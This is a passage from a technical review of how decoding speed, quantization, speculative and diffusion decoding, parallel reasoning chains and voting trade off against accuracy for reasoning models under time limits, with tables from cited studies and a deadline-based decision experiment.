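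Long reasoning chains are difficult for converted models because a wrong token also changes the fixed-size memory, which affects every later token. Earlier conversion methods trained the hybrid only on existing text, so it never learned to recover from its own mistakes, and its reasoning often ended in repetition. Raje and colleagues had the hybrid write its own chains and used the original model to correct each token. After 400 million tokens of this training, the Qwen hybrid scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.1% after the same amount of training on existing text. Its AIME scores were still rising when training ended at 2 billion tokens, so further training might reduce the loss in accuracy.

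Some recent open models, including Kimi K3, mix the two kinds of layers without starting from a trained transformer. Kimi K3 scores 90.7% on AIME 2026 at its highest effort setting, which suggests that a model with this hybrid design can reason well.

### Several tokens per pass

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and can fill in several of them in each pass. It predicts each position independently of the tokens it chooses for the others in that pass. If the next two words should be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", it may write "New Angeles". Decoders therefore usually accept only the tokens predicted with high confidence and leave the rest for later passes.

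Block diffusion applies this to one block of text at a time. The model writes the blocks in order and fills in the positions within each in parallel. In *DreamReasoner-8B*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such a model for long reasoning, starting from the base version of Qwen3-8B. The table compares it with the ordinary Qwen3-8B and SDAR, an earlier block diffusion model with 30 billion parameters.

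| Model | Block size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | – | 76.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| DreamReasoner-8B | 4 | 73.8% | 65.0% | 51.3% |
| DreamReasoner-8B | 32 | 68.3% | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| SDAR-30B | 4 | 73.4% | 59.2% | 29.0% |
| SDAR-30B | 32 | 47.1% | 23.3% | 2.6% |

Larger blocks allow more tokens per pass, but SDAR lost most of its accuracy when it used them. DreamReasoner lost much less because its training began with blocks of 4 and then mixed in larger ones.

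DreamReasoner decodes more slowly near the start of a response than near the end, so a deadline that cuts the reasoning short reduces its average speed-up. It produces only 1.2 to 1.6 tokens per pass near the start, because it is confident about few of them, and 2.8 to 3.5 near the end. If the rate rose steadily from 1.4 to 3.2, it would average 2.2 tokens per pass over the whole response but only 1.8 over the first half.

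Wu and colleagues measure speed in passes rather than seconds, and report an average of about 2.1 tokens per pass during the thinking phase on AIME 2025. If a pass took as long as an ordinary decoding step, DreamReasoner would generate about twice as many tokens as Qwen3-8B in the same time. Those extra tokens would have to raise its accuracy by about 2 to 4 points to make up for what it loses, which is realistic when the deadline is tight. But a diffusion model also has to beat multi-token prediction, which gave Sah's small Gemma model about 2.6 tokens per cycle without a deliberate loss of accuracy.

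A looser confidence threshold can help somewhat. When the decoder accepted less certain tokens next to reliable ones, its speed during thinking rose from 2.1 to 2.8 tokens per pass on AIME 2025, but only from 1.7 to 1.9 on the programming test. Decoding sped up more during the final answers, and accuracy fell only slightly.

### Diffusion models against the clock

Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Couple*, address the "New Angeles" problem directly. Their method, Codpula, adds a component that models how the tokens in one pass depend on each other. These are results for the diffusion model LLaDA-2.0 with a fixed number of tokens per pass:

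| Tokens per pass | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, Codpula | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, Codpula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.3% | 81.4% | 65.6% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 75.3% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| 8 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 2.4% | 12.7% | 1.4% | 12.0% |

For the original model, going from two to four tokens per pass lowers accuracy by less than 2 points on GSM8K but by 10 on MATH-500. Going from four to eight lowers it by about 30 points on both. Longer reasoning would rarely recover that much, so decoding speed has a practical limit here.

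Shao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against measured seconds per question, letting the number of tokens per pass vary. On AIME 2024, Codpula reached the same accuracy 2.95 times as fast as another way of decoding LLaDA-2.0. Part of the speed-up came from shorter answers, so it doesn't measure decoding speed alone. In another test, Codpula's extra calculations made the same number of passes take 7–8% longer.

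Speeding up diffusion decoding without improving the model usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Oved and Wolf (2026) timed five decoders for LLaDA-8B on an A100. Their own decoder, measured coupling, tests how accepting one token would change the model's confidence in the others.

| Decoder | GSM8K: time | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH: time | MATH: accuracy |
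|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 32.42 s | 77.9% | 26.21 s | 33.8% |
| Fast-dLLM | 10.00 s | 78.2% | 10.32 s | 33.4% |
| Mean-field | 8.10 s | 76.6% | 8.18 s | 32.0% |
| DAWN | 7.29 s | 77.8% | 8.01 s | 32.3% |
| Measured coupling | 5.86 s | 76.3% | 6.05 s | 31.2% |

Fast-dLLM is three times as fast as decoding one token at a time and about as accurate. The best method depends on the deadline. With about six seconds per answer, only measured coupling finishes on average. With eight seconds, DAWN is more accurate, and with a little over ten, Fast-dLLM is more accurate than both. The differences on GSM8K are close to the noise, but the 2.2-point difference between Fast-dLLM and measured coupling on MATH is more reliable because it comes from 5,000 problems.

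Oved and Wolf also varied each decoder's threshold. At accuracies both decoders could reach, measured coupling was faster than mean-field decoding on GSM8K and on a set of basic programming problems. On HumanEval, another programming test, which decoder was faster depended on the accuracy level.

The answers in this experiment were limited to 256 tokens, so the time saved couldn't go into longer reasoning. The baseline, one-token diffusion decoding, was also slow, so a large speed-up over it doesn't imply an advantage over an ordinary language model. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has about 16 GB of weights, and at an A100's full memory bandwidth it could generate 256 tokens in about two seconds. Even the fastest decoder in the table took almost three times as long. The main timings apparently don't use a key-value cache, and adding one would narrow the gap.

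### When looser checking makes answers longer

Lossy speculative decoding loosens the rule for accepting drafted tokens. This produces more tokens per pass but changes the text, including its length.

If a looser acceptance rule yields *a* times as many tokens per pass and makes the response λ times as long, the response takes λ/*a* times as many passes. It finishes sooner only if *a* is greater than λ. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* tests five such rules with 12 pairs of target and draft models on six benchmarks. At the loosest settings, *a* averaged 1.34 and λ averaged 1.54, which would mean about 15% more passes.

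The effects of the looser rule varied widely between tests. In the median test, responses were only 8% longer and the number of passes fell by 7%. But in 114 of 360 tests, the looser rule needed more passes than the lossless one. With one of its draft modules, Llama-3.1-8B wrote responses more than three times as long on average.

In tests, large cuts in the number of passes often came with large losses of accuracy. On AIME 2024, one rule cut the passes of Qwen3-8B by 45%, and accuracy fell from 70% to 23%. If each pass takes the same time, the system runs 1.8 times as fast, which is 0.86 doublings of speed. Each doubling would therefore have to add about 55 points of accuracy to make up for the loss.

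The most cautious rule did better, reducing passes by 14% on average and accuracy by only half a point. That reduction in passes is equivalent to about 0.2 doublings of thinking time, or roughly one point of accuracy when a doubling adds five, so the rule could slightly improve accuracy under a tight deadline. The draft model also matters. With Qwen3-1.7B drafting for Qwen3-8B, the looser rules cut passes by 29% on average, responses became 10% shorter, and accuracy fell by two points or more in only 4 of 25 graded tests.

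The extra length seems to come from unlikely tokens. Under four of the five rules, the tokens that only the looser rule accepted had a median probability of 1% to 9% according to the target model. For tokens that both rules accepted, it was 78% to 93%. In the two reasoning models studied most closely, nearly all of the extra text was thinking. The paper doesn't explain why an unlikely token should lead to more thinking. The effect also depends on the sampling settings. With the settings recommended for Qwen3-8B, three of the rules no longer lengthened responses on two of the benchmarks.

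Forcing an answer can recover some of the lost accuracy. When the researchers made the model stop reasoning in 1,132 runs that were still going near their token limit, correct answers rose from 126 to 439. On GSM8K, half or more of the extra tokens came after the model had already written the right answer, so a system that forces an answer at the deadline would lose little accuracy from them.

On the harder problems of AIME 2024, however, gpt-oss-20b first wrote the right answer after a median of 3,865 tokens with the looser rules, compared with 1,721 under lossless checking. With the looser rules it produced only about 1.4 times as many tokens per pass, so it would take about 1.6 times as long to reach the answer, and forcing can't undo that delay.

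### Fewer bits per weight

Weights stored in fewer bits take less time to read. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of Qwen3-8B's weights as 15.26 GB at 16 bits, 8.94 GB at 8 bits and 5.68 GB at 4 bits. If decoding time is spent entirely on reading weights, the 8-bit version is 1.7 times as fast as the 16-bit original and the 4-bit version 2.7 times as fast. Where doubling the length of reasoning adds five points of accuracy, the 8-bit version can score about 4 points below the original at equal length, and the 4-bit version about 7 points below, and still match it under the same time limit. The real speed-ups are smaller, because the processor has to convert the compressed weights back before multiplying with them.

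Compression can also stop accuracy from improving with more tokens, as it did for the 2- to 3-bit models that Sukthanker and Cameron tested. In that case, generating tokens faster can't make up for the accuracy lost to compression.

Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters at all three precisions, with budgets from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens. Their main comparisons hold memory constant, not time. On AIME 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up about the same memory. On programming problems, 8 or 16 bits also worked better. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge, 4-bit weights were generally the best use of memory, perhaps because a larger model can store more facts.

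For a single chain, memory use is a reasonable guide to the time per token, because the processor reads nearly all of the weights and the cache at every step. The two models in the AIME comparison use 8.94 and 9.30 GB, so they should run at similar speeds, and the 8-bit model would probably also win under a time limit. But the time for a whole answer also depends on the number of tokens, so memory use predicts it poorly.

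A small model with a long chain can be both slower and less accurate than a larger one. At 8 bits, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was more accurate with 6,000 tokens than the 0.6-billion one with 18,000. Over the whole chain, the smaller model reads about 30 terabytes of weights and cache, which takes at least 9 seconds on an H100. The larger one reads about 13.5 terabytes, which takes at least 4 seconds. Kim and colleagues' own latency analysis gives the same ordering, because the number of tokens dominates the total time.

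## Is a fixed time better spent on one long chain or on many?

On a lightly loaded machine, several chains can share each reading of the weights, so running them together generates many more tokens than running one chain but takes little more time. Lengthening a single chain adds time for every token. The better choice can therefore depend on whether the budget is set in seconds or in tokens.

Wang and colleagues give an example with s1.1-32B on MATH-500. To score about 83.3%, a single chain needed roughly 2,500 tokens, while majority voting needed about 21,600 in total, nearly nine times as many. But the voting chains together generated tokens 16 times as fast as the single chain, which took 1.6 times as long as voting to reach that score. If there were 16 chains, each had about 1,350 tokens, a little over half the length of the single chain.

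Voting helps if it adds more accuracy than the model loses by writing shorter chains. In the earlier H100 example, each of 15 chains ran 18% slower than a single chain would. In a fixed time, each is therefore 18% shorter, or 0.28 doublings of length. If a doubling adds five points, the shorter length lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, and voting only has to add more than that. But if the machine had no spare capacity, each of 16 chains would run at a sixteenth of the speed and be four doublings shorter. Voting would rarely make up the 20 points lost.

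Real systems can come close to running many chains at once without slowing each one down. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), processing 32 sequences together produced 27.1 times as many tokens per second as processing them one at a time, so each ran at about 85% of its speed alone.

### Longer chains first, then more of them

Wang and colleagues report that going from 1 to 16 chains improved s1.1-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 by nearly 10 points with almost no added time. Using 64 chains improved accuracy only slightly more. In their detailed results, extra chains alone gave smaller gains of 2.8 to 4.4 points.

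The table compares accuracy from the same results at roughly equal times, with the token limit for each chain in brackets. Speculation roughly doubles the token limit that fits into the same time.

| Time | One chain | Several chains | One chain with speculation | Several chains with speculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91–97 s | 75.0% (1,024) | 79.4% (1,024) | 83.4% (2,048) | 85.9% (2,048) |
| 158–179 s | 83.4% (2,048) | 86.2% (2,048) | 84.9% (4,096) | 91.7% (4,096) |
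| 242–285 s | 84.9% (4,096) | 88.3% (4,096) | 85.4% (8,192) | 92.7% (8,192) |

With about 95 seconds, extra chains raised accuracy by 4.4 points, about half the gain from using speculative decoding to make a single chain longer. With more time, extra chains helped more than extra length, because a single chain gained little beyond 2,048 tokens.

The combination was best in every row. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 82.3% in 57 seconds, while a single chain with speculation scored 75.0% in 56 seconds. The score of 92.7% took 283 seconds. At 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the combination scored about three points more than several chains without speculation. Speculation shouldn't change accuracy, so the combination probably used more chains, though some of the difference could be chance.

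*SWE-Lego* (2026) finds the same order with agents that fix software bugs. When time was short, letting one agent take more turns worked best. Accuracy began to level off at around 100 to 140 turns, and beyond that, running several agents and having a checking model choose among their solutions worked better.

### Why the best mix depends on the model

Wang and colleagues found that faster decoding mattered most for a model trained to reason at length, such as QwQ-32B, because it allows a longer chain, which adds a lot of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no such training, and its accuracy hardly rose with length, so extra speed is of little use to it. Running more chains helped it much more, because separate attempts can try different approaches.

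A reasoning model can still benefit from running more than one chain. QwQ-32B reached 80.1% on MATH-500 in 30 seconds with parallel chains, while a single chain took 1.4 times as long to reach a similar score. The model's best setting on the AIME exams combined 16 chains with four drafted tokens.

Parallel chains and speculative decoding use the same spare arithmetic capacity, so running more chains leaves less for speculation. With five drafted tokens, the model processes six positions per chain in each pass, or 96 positions for 16 chains. An A100 can handle roughly 150 positions before arithmetic takes longer than reading 16-bit weights. With 64 chains, the model would have to process 384 positions, and each pass would take much longer.

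### Many answers without thinking

If many short chains can replace a long one, a model might not need to think before answering at all. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In their method, called NoThinking, they filled the model's thinking section with a statement that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to writing a solution.

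With tight token limits, NoThinking often scored higher than ordinary thinking even with a single attempt. On AMC 2023, a competition easier than AIME, it scored 51.3% with 700 tokens, compared with 28.9% for ordinary thinking. With around 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking scored higher on a single attempt, but NoThinking was more likely to get at least one right answer when both had two or more attempts.

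These are the AIME 2024 results for several ways of choosing among the attempts, with a limit of 3,500 tokens per chain:

| Way of choosing | Thinking | NoThinking |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident answer | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Majority voting | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Voting weighted by confidence | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Perfect choice (pass@k) | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Confidence here measures how strongly the model favors some tokens over others. In the weighted vote, the answer ranked r-th out of N by confidence gets √(N − r + 1) points, and the system adds up the points for matching answers. With 16 chains, the most confident counts four times as much as the least confident.

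The two modes differ by only one problem under either kind of voting. The gap between voting and a perfect choice is much larger, about 27 points.

On the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems, NoThinking with several chains scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for a single chain with unlimited thinking. Ma and colleagues say that NoThinking had a ninth of the latency, but they measure latency as the number of tokens in the longest chain. The time saved in seconds also depends on how much the chains slow one another down. If 15 or 16 chains each generated tokens 18% more slowly than one chain alone, as in the H100 example, NoThinking would still take about a seventh of the time.

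Parallel chains do best when a program can check the answers. On formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean can verify, NoThinking matched full thinking with one-seventh as many tokens in its longest chain and one-quarter as many in total.

### When the chains fill the memory

Long reasoning chains can make parallel scaling slow even on a machine with no other users. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, ran 64 chains per question on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. The table shows their results on AIME 2025, including those for STEP, their method of dropping weak chains early.

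| Model | One chain | 64 chains with voting | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.3%, 145 s | 86.7%, 1,430 s | 88.3%, 675 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 77.5%, 204 s | 83.3%, 2,259 s | 85.0%, 891 s |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 78.3%, 194 s | 86.7%, 1,687 s | 87.5%, 519 s |

Voting on 64 chains took about 9 to 11 times as long as a single chain. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26,400 tokens per chain, and each token adds about 147 kilobytes to the cache, so 64 chains of that length need about 250 GB. When the memory is full, the serving software pauses some chains and has to rebuild their caches before they can continue. In one test with the smallest model, waiting made up about 40% of the time.

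STEP uses the model's internal state to decide which chains to drop:

1. A very small neural network reads the internal state at the end of each reasoning step and estimates the chance that the chain will end in a right answer. Liang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong chains.
2. When the memory is full, the program deletes the chain with the lowest average score.
3. The remaining chains vote, and chains with higher scores count for more.

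STEP's lead over ordinary voting on AIME is at most about half a problem, so its clear benefit is speed. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter model on another competition, ordinary voting spent 1,526 seconds waiting in the queue and 1,256 seconds decoding. STEP spent no time waiting and 1,024 seconds decoding, so most of the time it saved was waiting time.

Even with STEP, answers took 2.7 to 4.7 times as long as a single chain. But the single chains had limits of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens and averaged at most 26,400, so most probably finished before reaching the limit. Someone willing to wait longer would gain little by raising the limit, but could gain several points of accuracy by running more chains.

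The same problem appears with fewer chains on a busy server. Barazandeh and colleagues found that heavy load roughly halved the speed of each answer, and extra chains for one question add to the load. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized hardware. They argue that on a large server with hundreds or thousands of requests, arithmetic is the main bottleneck and the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of the budget.

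### Deciding in advance how many chains to run

Many questions don't need a vote, so a program can save tokens by running chains one after another and stopping when enough of them agree. But this loses the time saved by running them in parallel. In *Seer Self-Consistency*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, Adaptive Consistency, with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The method used 35% fewer tokens than ordinary voting but took 48% longer.

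Their own method, SeerSC, first asks the model for M quick answers without reasoning. It then calculates how much these answers disagree, using their entropy

E = −Σ w log w,

where w is the share of each distinct answer, weighted by the model's confidence. E is 0 if all the answers agree and log M if they are all different and equally confident. Below a tenth of log M, the question gets one reasoning chain. Between a tenth and a third it gets half the maximum number, and above that it gets the maximum. All the chains for a question can then start together.

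These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Ordinary voting | SeerSC |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.9%, 8.4 s | 93.0%, 5.3 s |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1%, 51.8 s | 48.6%, 37.8 s |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4%, 158.6 s | 74.1%, 151.8 s |
| AIME 2025 | 58.6%, 174.7 s | 60.2%, 173.8 s |

SeerSC saved 37% of the time on MATH-500 but almost none on AIME, where the quick answers usually disagreed and most questions got the full number of chains.

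As with M1, the MATH-500 times are probably each question's share of the server's time, not how long one user would wait. On an A100, the GPU used in these tests, a 7-billion-parameter model could generate at most about 770 tokens in a single chain in 5.3 seconds, which is very short for a reasoning model that scores 93%. A single user with an idle GPU would probably save less time, because the wait depends mainly on the longest chain.

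### What voting can't do

With enough chains, majority voting solves exactly the questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose each chain has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 30% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the remaining answers scattered. The right answer wins the vote about 68% of the time with 16 chains and 83% with 64. If the two chances are swapped, it wins about 32% of the time with 16 chains and 17% with 64, so voting over 64 chains is worse than using a single chain, which is right 30% of the time.

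Choosing among many chains can't help if none of them reaches the right answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easier problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more samples, so accuracy levels off at any practical budget.

Later attempts can instead build on earlier ones, but then they can't start until the earlier ones finish. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) compares how long several methods take on problems from the 2024 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Voting on 128 separate chains took 366 seconds, while three methods that work in successive rounds took 733 to 1,382 seconds.

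A system can also choose between alternatives after each step. In beam search, a model writes several versions of the next step and a second model scores them. *SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) had a smaller model write these versions once the solution was going well. This took up to 18% less time than ordinary beam search and did not lower accuracy.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two correct programs or essays rarely match word for word, so a vote can't count them as the same answer. On a programming benchmark, Ma and colleagues had to take the most confident answer instead, and NoThinking did worse there than on mathematics. Liang and colleagues note that STEP would need another way of combining answers for code or long texts.

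### Models trained to branch

Separate chains can't shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. But many solutions contain independent parts, and a model can learn to work on those at the same time.

*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to do this. The model reasons normally until it writes a list of independent subtasks. A program then sends each subtask to the model as a separate request, joins the results, and lets the model continue from the combined text. Training began with 959 ordinary chains that another model had rewritten in this format. The final stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded right answers and gave a small bonus if branching shortened the longest path, the sequence of tokens that determines the waiting time.

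Across six mathematics benchmarks, ThreadWeaver scored 71.9%, compared with 72.2% for a version with similar training but no branching. Branching cut the average length of the longest path from 15,100 to 13,200 tokens. The speed-up was 1.53x on Minerva Math, where many problems contain separate calculations, but only 1.14x on AIME 2024 and 1.03x on AIME 2025.

Lian and colleagues also measured seconds on 50 MATH-500 problems. Branching across four GPUs took 142 seconds on average, and ordinary decoding on one GPU took 162, a speed-up of 1.14. Amdahl's law explains why the gain is so small. If a share p of the work splits evenly into k branches, the speed-up is

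1/((1 − p) + p/k).

With four branches, a speed-up of 1.14 corresponds to only about a sixth of the work running in parallel. Splitting the weights across the four GPUs might help more, since this made a 14-billion-parameter model 1.7 times as fast in tests by Zhao, Lv and colleagues.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, argue that earlier systems missed much of the work that could run in parallel. Reasoning models often try one approach, give up and try another, and these attempts don't have to happen in order. The researchers used a language model to classify steps in chains written for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. For DeepSeek-V4, alternative attempts made up 65.5% of the steps that could run in parallel, and subtasks made up the rest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to branch in both ways and measured its times on AIME 2024:

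| Difficulty | Problems | Total tokens | Longest path | Parallel | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13 | 21,300 | 12,500 | 188 s | 304 s |
| Medium | 11 | 36,800 | 21,200 | 336 s | 465 s |
| Hard | 6 | 50,300 | 29,000 | 487 s | 716 s |

Parallel branches made the model 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. However, the sequential times appear to be for generating all the branches one after another, since they match the total tokens at a steady 70 to 80 tokens per second. An ordinary model might not write that much text. The longest path averages about 19,000 tokens over the 30 problems, and the unbranched model in Lian and colleagues' experiment used 19,400 on the same exam. The two models were trained differently, but the comparison suggests that Parason may save little time over an ordinary chain.

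Its results are more promising when the longest path is limited. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 34.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens and from 41.8% to 60.3% with 8,192, but by only 5.5 points with 24,576. The model could branch before this training, so the gains come from learning to branch more effectively or to reason better in general, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

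## What is faster reasoning worth when late answers are discarded?

In the truncation experiments, a chain that runs out of time still yields an answer. Under a hard deadline, a late answer is useless, because the system has already carried out a default action, such as rejecting a sample. The formula for finished and cut chains still works if the default action takes the place of the cut chains:

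value at the deadline = (share on time) × (value of on-time answers) + (share late) × (value of the default).

Faster decoding can then help even if the model does no extra thinking, because more of its answers arrive before the deadline. But even an answer that arrives in time adds nothing if it matches the default.

### Laboratory decisions with a known best action

Barazandeh and colleagues, who also ran the server experiment on how load delays answers, built their simulated laboratory so that they could calculate the exact value of every decision. The model sees noisy measurements from one of two processes, drawing optical fiber or making quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles), and must accept or reject the sample. Before any measurement, the sample is equally likely to be in any of 42 hidden states, so Bayes' rule gives the exact probability p that it is good. As in the server experiment,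 the payoff is 1 for accepting a good sample and −1 for accepting a bad one, so accepting is worth 2p − 1 on average. Rejecting is again the default and is worth about 0.

The researchers compared direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 with the same model's answers after thinking at low effort. Without a deadline, thinking was clearly better. Over 1,200 decisions, the average loss relative to the best action was 0.268 for direct answers and 0.057 with thinking. The researchers detected no further improvement at medium or high effort. Most of the loss from direct answers (0.189) came from asking for more work on good samples when no time was left for it, so the later experiments let the model only accept or reject samples.

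In one case, the measurements implied a 99.98% chance that the sample was good. The direct mode rejected it, while the thinking mode accepted it but took 3.7 seconds. With a 2.1-second deadline, the system therefore rejected a good sample. To measure how much such cases matter, the researchers ran both modes on 600 new decisions at five deadlines, generating a new answer each time.

| Deadline | Advantage of thinking over direct answers |
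|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 0.005 |
| 4 s | 0.062 |
| 6 s | 0.105 |
| 10 s | 0.098 |
| 60 s | 0.123 |

At 2.1 seconds, 98.8% of the direct answers and 54.5% of the thinking answers arrived in time. The advantage of thinking grew by 0.118 between the shortest and longest deadlines, with a 98.75% confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.172. The changes from one deadline to the next are less certain. Halving every response time would make a 2.1-second deadline roughly equivalent to the 4-second one in the table, and thinking would gain about 0.06. With a 10-second deadline, the same speed-up would add little.

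This experiment timed answers from when the request was sent. In a real laboratory, the clock would start when the measurement became available. When Barazandeh and colleagues counted from that moment, they included the median of 4.6 seconds their program took to prepare and space out requests. At least 96.5% of answers in both modes then missed the 2.1-second deadline, and faster decoding could have made hardly any of them on time. Starting before all the evidence is in would save time, but Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, points out that early computation rests on incomplete evidence.

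### When the slow answers are the valuable ones

A simple way to estimate the value of a reasoning mode under a deadline is to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. This can be badly wrong. Let T be 1 if an answer arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be its gain over the default. The gain the system actually gets is the average of Tv, while the simple estimate multiplies the average of T by the average of v. The difference is the covariance with its sign reversed:

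E[T]E[v] − E[Tv] = −Cov(T, v).

Now suppose that a share t of the answers is on time, with an average gain of v₁, and that the late ones would have gained v₂ on average. Then E[v] = t v₁ + (1 − t) v₂ and E[Tv] = t v₁, so the estimate is too high by

t(1 − t)(v₂ − v₁).

(This assumes that all answers are valid. Otherwise t is the on-time share among valid answers, and the result has to be multiplied by the share that is valid.)

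In the paper's example, half the answers arrive on time. These gain 0.05 on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.35, so the average over all answers is 0.2. Multiplying that average by the share of answers that arrive on time gives an estimated gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate.

Faster reasoning can increase the gain by a larger factor than it increases the on-time rate. In the same example, a faster system that delivered every answer on time would double the on-time rate but raise the gain eightfold, from 0.025 to 0.2.

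Barazandeh and colleagues tested whether real answers behave like this. They collected one direct and one thinking answer from Haiku for each of 1,200 new decisions, using a prompt that allowed 60 seconds. They then compared the recorded arrival times with shorter deadlines, so the answers were the same at every deadline. With a 2.1-second deadline, on-time thinking answers gained 0.051 on average, and late ones would have gained 0.251.

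| Deadline | Thinking answers on time | Estimated gain, thinking | Actual gain, thinking | Actual gain, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 45% | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.049 |
| 4 s | 70% | 0.099 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| 6 s | 90% | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.050 |
| 10 s | 99.7% | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.050 |

The table's estimates are averages over groups of similar decisions. Without this grouping, the estimate at 2.1 seconds would be even higher, at 0.073. At 4 seconds, the simple estimate makes thinking look twice as good as answering directly, although the two were about equal. Between 2.1 and 6 seconds, the share of thinking answers that arrived on time doubled, but their actual gain increased more than fivefold.

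Haiku decides for itself how much to think, which explains much of this. With thinking enabled, 96% of the answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds contained no thinking, and they gained about as much as direct answers. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none met that deadline. Decisions that call for more thought may also have more at stake, so the extra thinking may not have caused the extra gain. Late answers still had higher gains when the researchers compared decisions that were about equally close.

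The error also depends on the default. When the researchers rescored the same answers with an unsafe default, which accepts every sample without a timely answer, the simple estimate understated thinking's advantage at 4 and 6 seconds. Late answers also hurt thinking's results much more. At 2.1 seconds, thinking trailed direct answers by 0.025 with the safe default and by 0.222 with the unsafe one.

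A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the main finding. Late thinking answers were again worth more than on-time ones (0.206 versus 0.066), and the simple estimate again overstated thinking's advantage. But the order of the two modes at 2.1 seconds didn't replicate. Thinking was 0.025 behind in the first run and 0.025 ahead in the repeat, where the confidence interval includes zero, so it is unclear which mode is better at that deadline.

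With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the researchers detected neither a benefit from thinking nor an effect of the deadline. Its average loss was 0.062 without thinking and 0.047 with it, and the advantage of thinking grew by 0.015 between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines (97.5% confidence interval −0.013 to 0.045). Sonnet's direct answers were already about as good as Haiku's thinking answers, so there may have been little benefit from thinking for a deadline to reduce.

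### One model at two speeds

The most direct evidence on the value of speed comes from a test of 480 decisions. The researchers timed Claude Opus 5.5 at standard speed and in the faster mode that Anthropic sells at twice the token price, and gave the same decisions to three other models. A third of the decisions were easy, a third were cases where two simple rules of thumb disagreed, and a third were hard cases where both rules were wrong. The table shows the average gain over rejecting every sample, which would have been 0.476 with perfect decisions.

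| Model | Cost per decision | By 2.1 s | By 4 s | By 10 s | By 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, direct | 0.03¢ | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.04¢ | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, direct | 0.5¢ | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Opus 5.5, standard | 1.9¢ | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Opus 5.5, accelerated | 3.8¢ | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |
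| Fable 5.1, thinking | 5.2¢ | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |

Accelerated Opus gained the most at every deadline from 4 seconds up. Its lead over the standard version was 0.170 at 2.1 seconds and 0.277 at 4 seconds, but less than 0.02 from 10 seconds on. The two versions' answers hardly differed in quality, and both versions came close to the maximum at 60 seconds.

The accelerated version gained as much by 4 seconds (0.438) as the standard one did by 10 (0.439). The faster mode therefore had the same effect as extending the deadline by a factor of about 2.5, close to the 2.25-fold difference in median response time. The relation f(r(T − t0)) applies here too, except that the curve now shows how much value has arrived by a given time instead of how accurate a cut chain is. Opus ran at low effort in both modes, and all of the benefit came from answers arriving sooner, not from longer thinking.

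With a 2.1-second deadline, Sonnet's direct answers beat accelerated Opus at about a seventh of the cost, so speeding up a strong model may be the wrong choice when the deadline is very tight. Opus also took longer on harder decisions, with its median response time rising from 2.8 seconds on easy ones to 7.8 on hard ones at standard speed, and from 1.3 to 3.2 when accelerated. It chose the best action on about nine in ten hard decisions at either speed, but no model gained more than 0.044 on them within 2.1 seconds, while perfect decisions would have gained 0.422.

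The faster mode cost an extra 1.96 cents per decision, so whether it is worth buying depends on the value of a sample. If accepting a good sample earns V dollars and accepting a bad one loses V, the extra cost pays off when V is larger than 0.0196 divided by the additional gain. This threshold is about 12 cents at 2.1 seconds and 7 cents at 4 seconds, but more than a dollar at 10 seconds.

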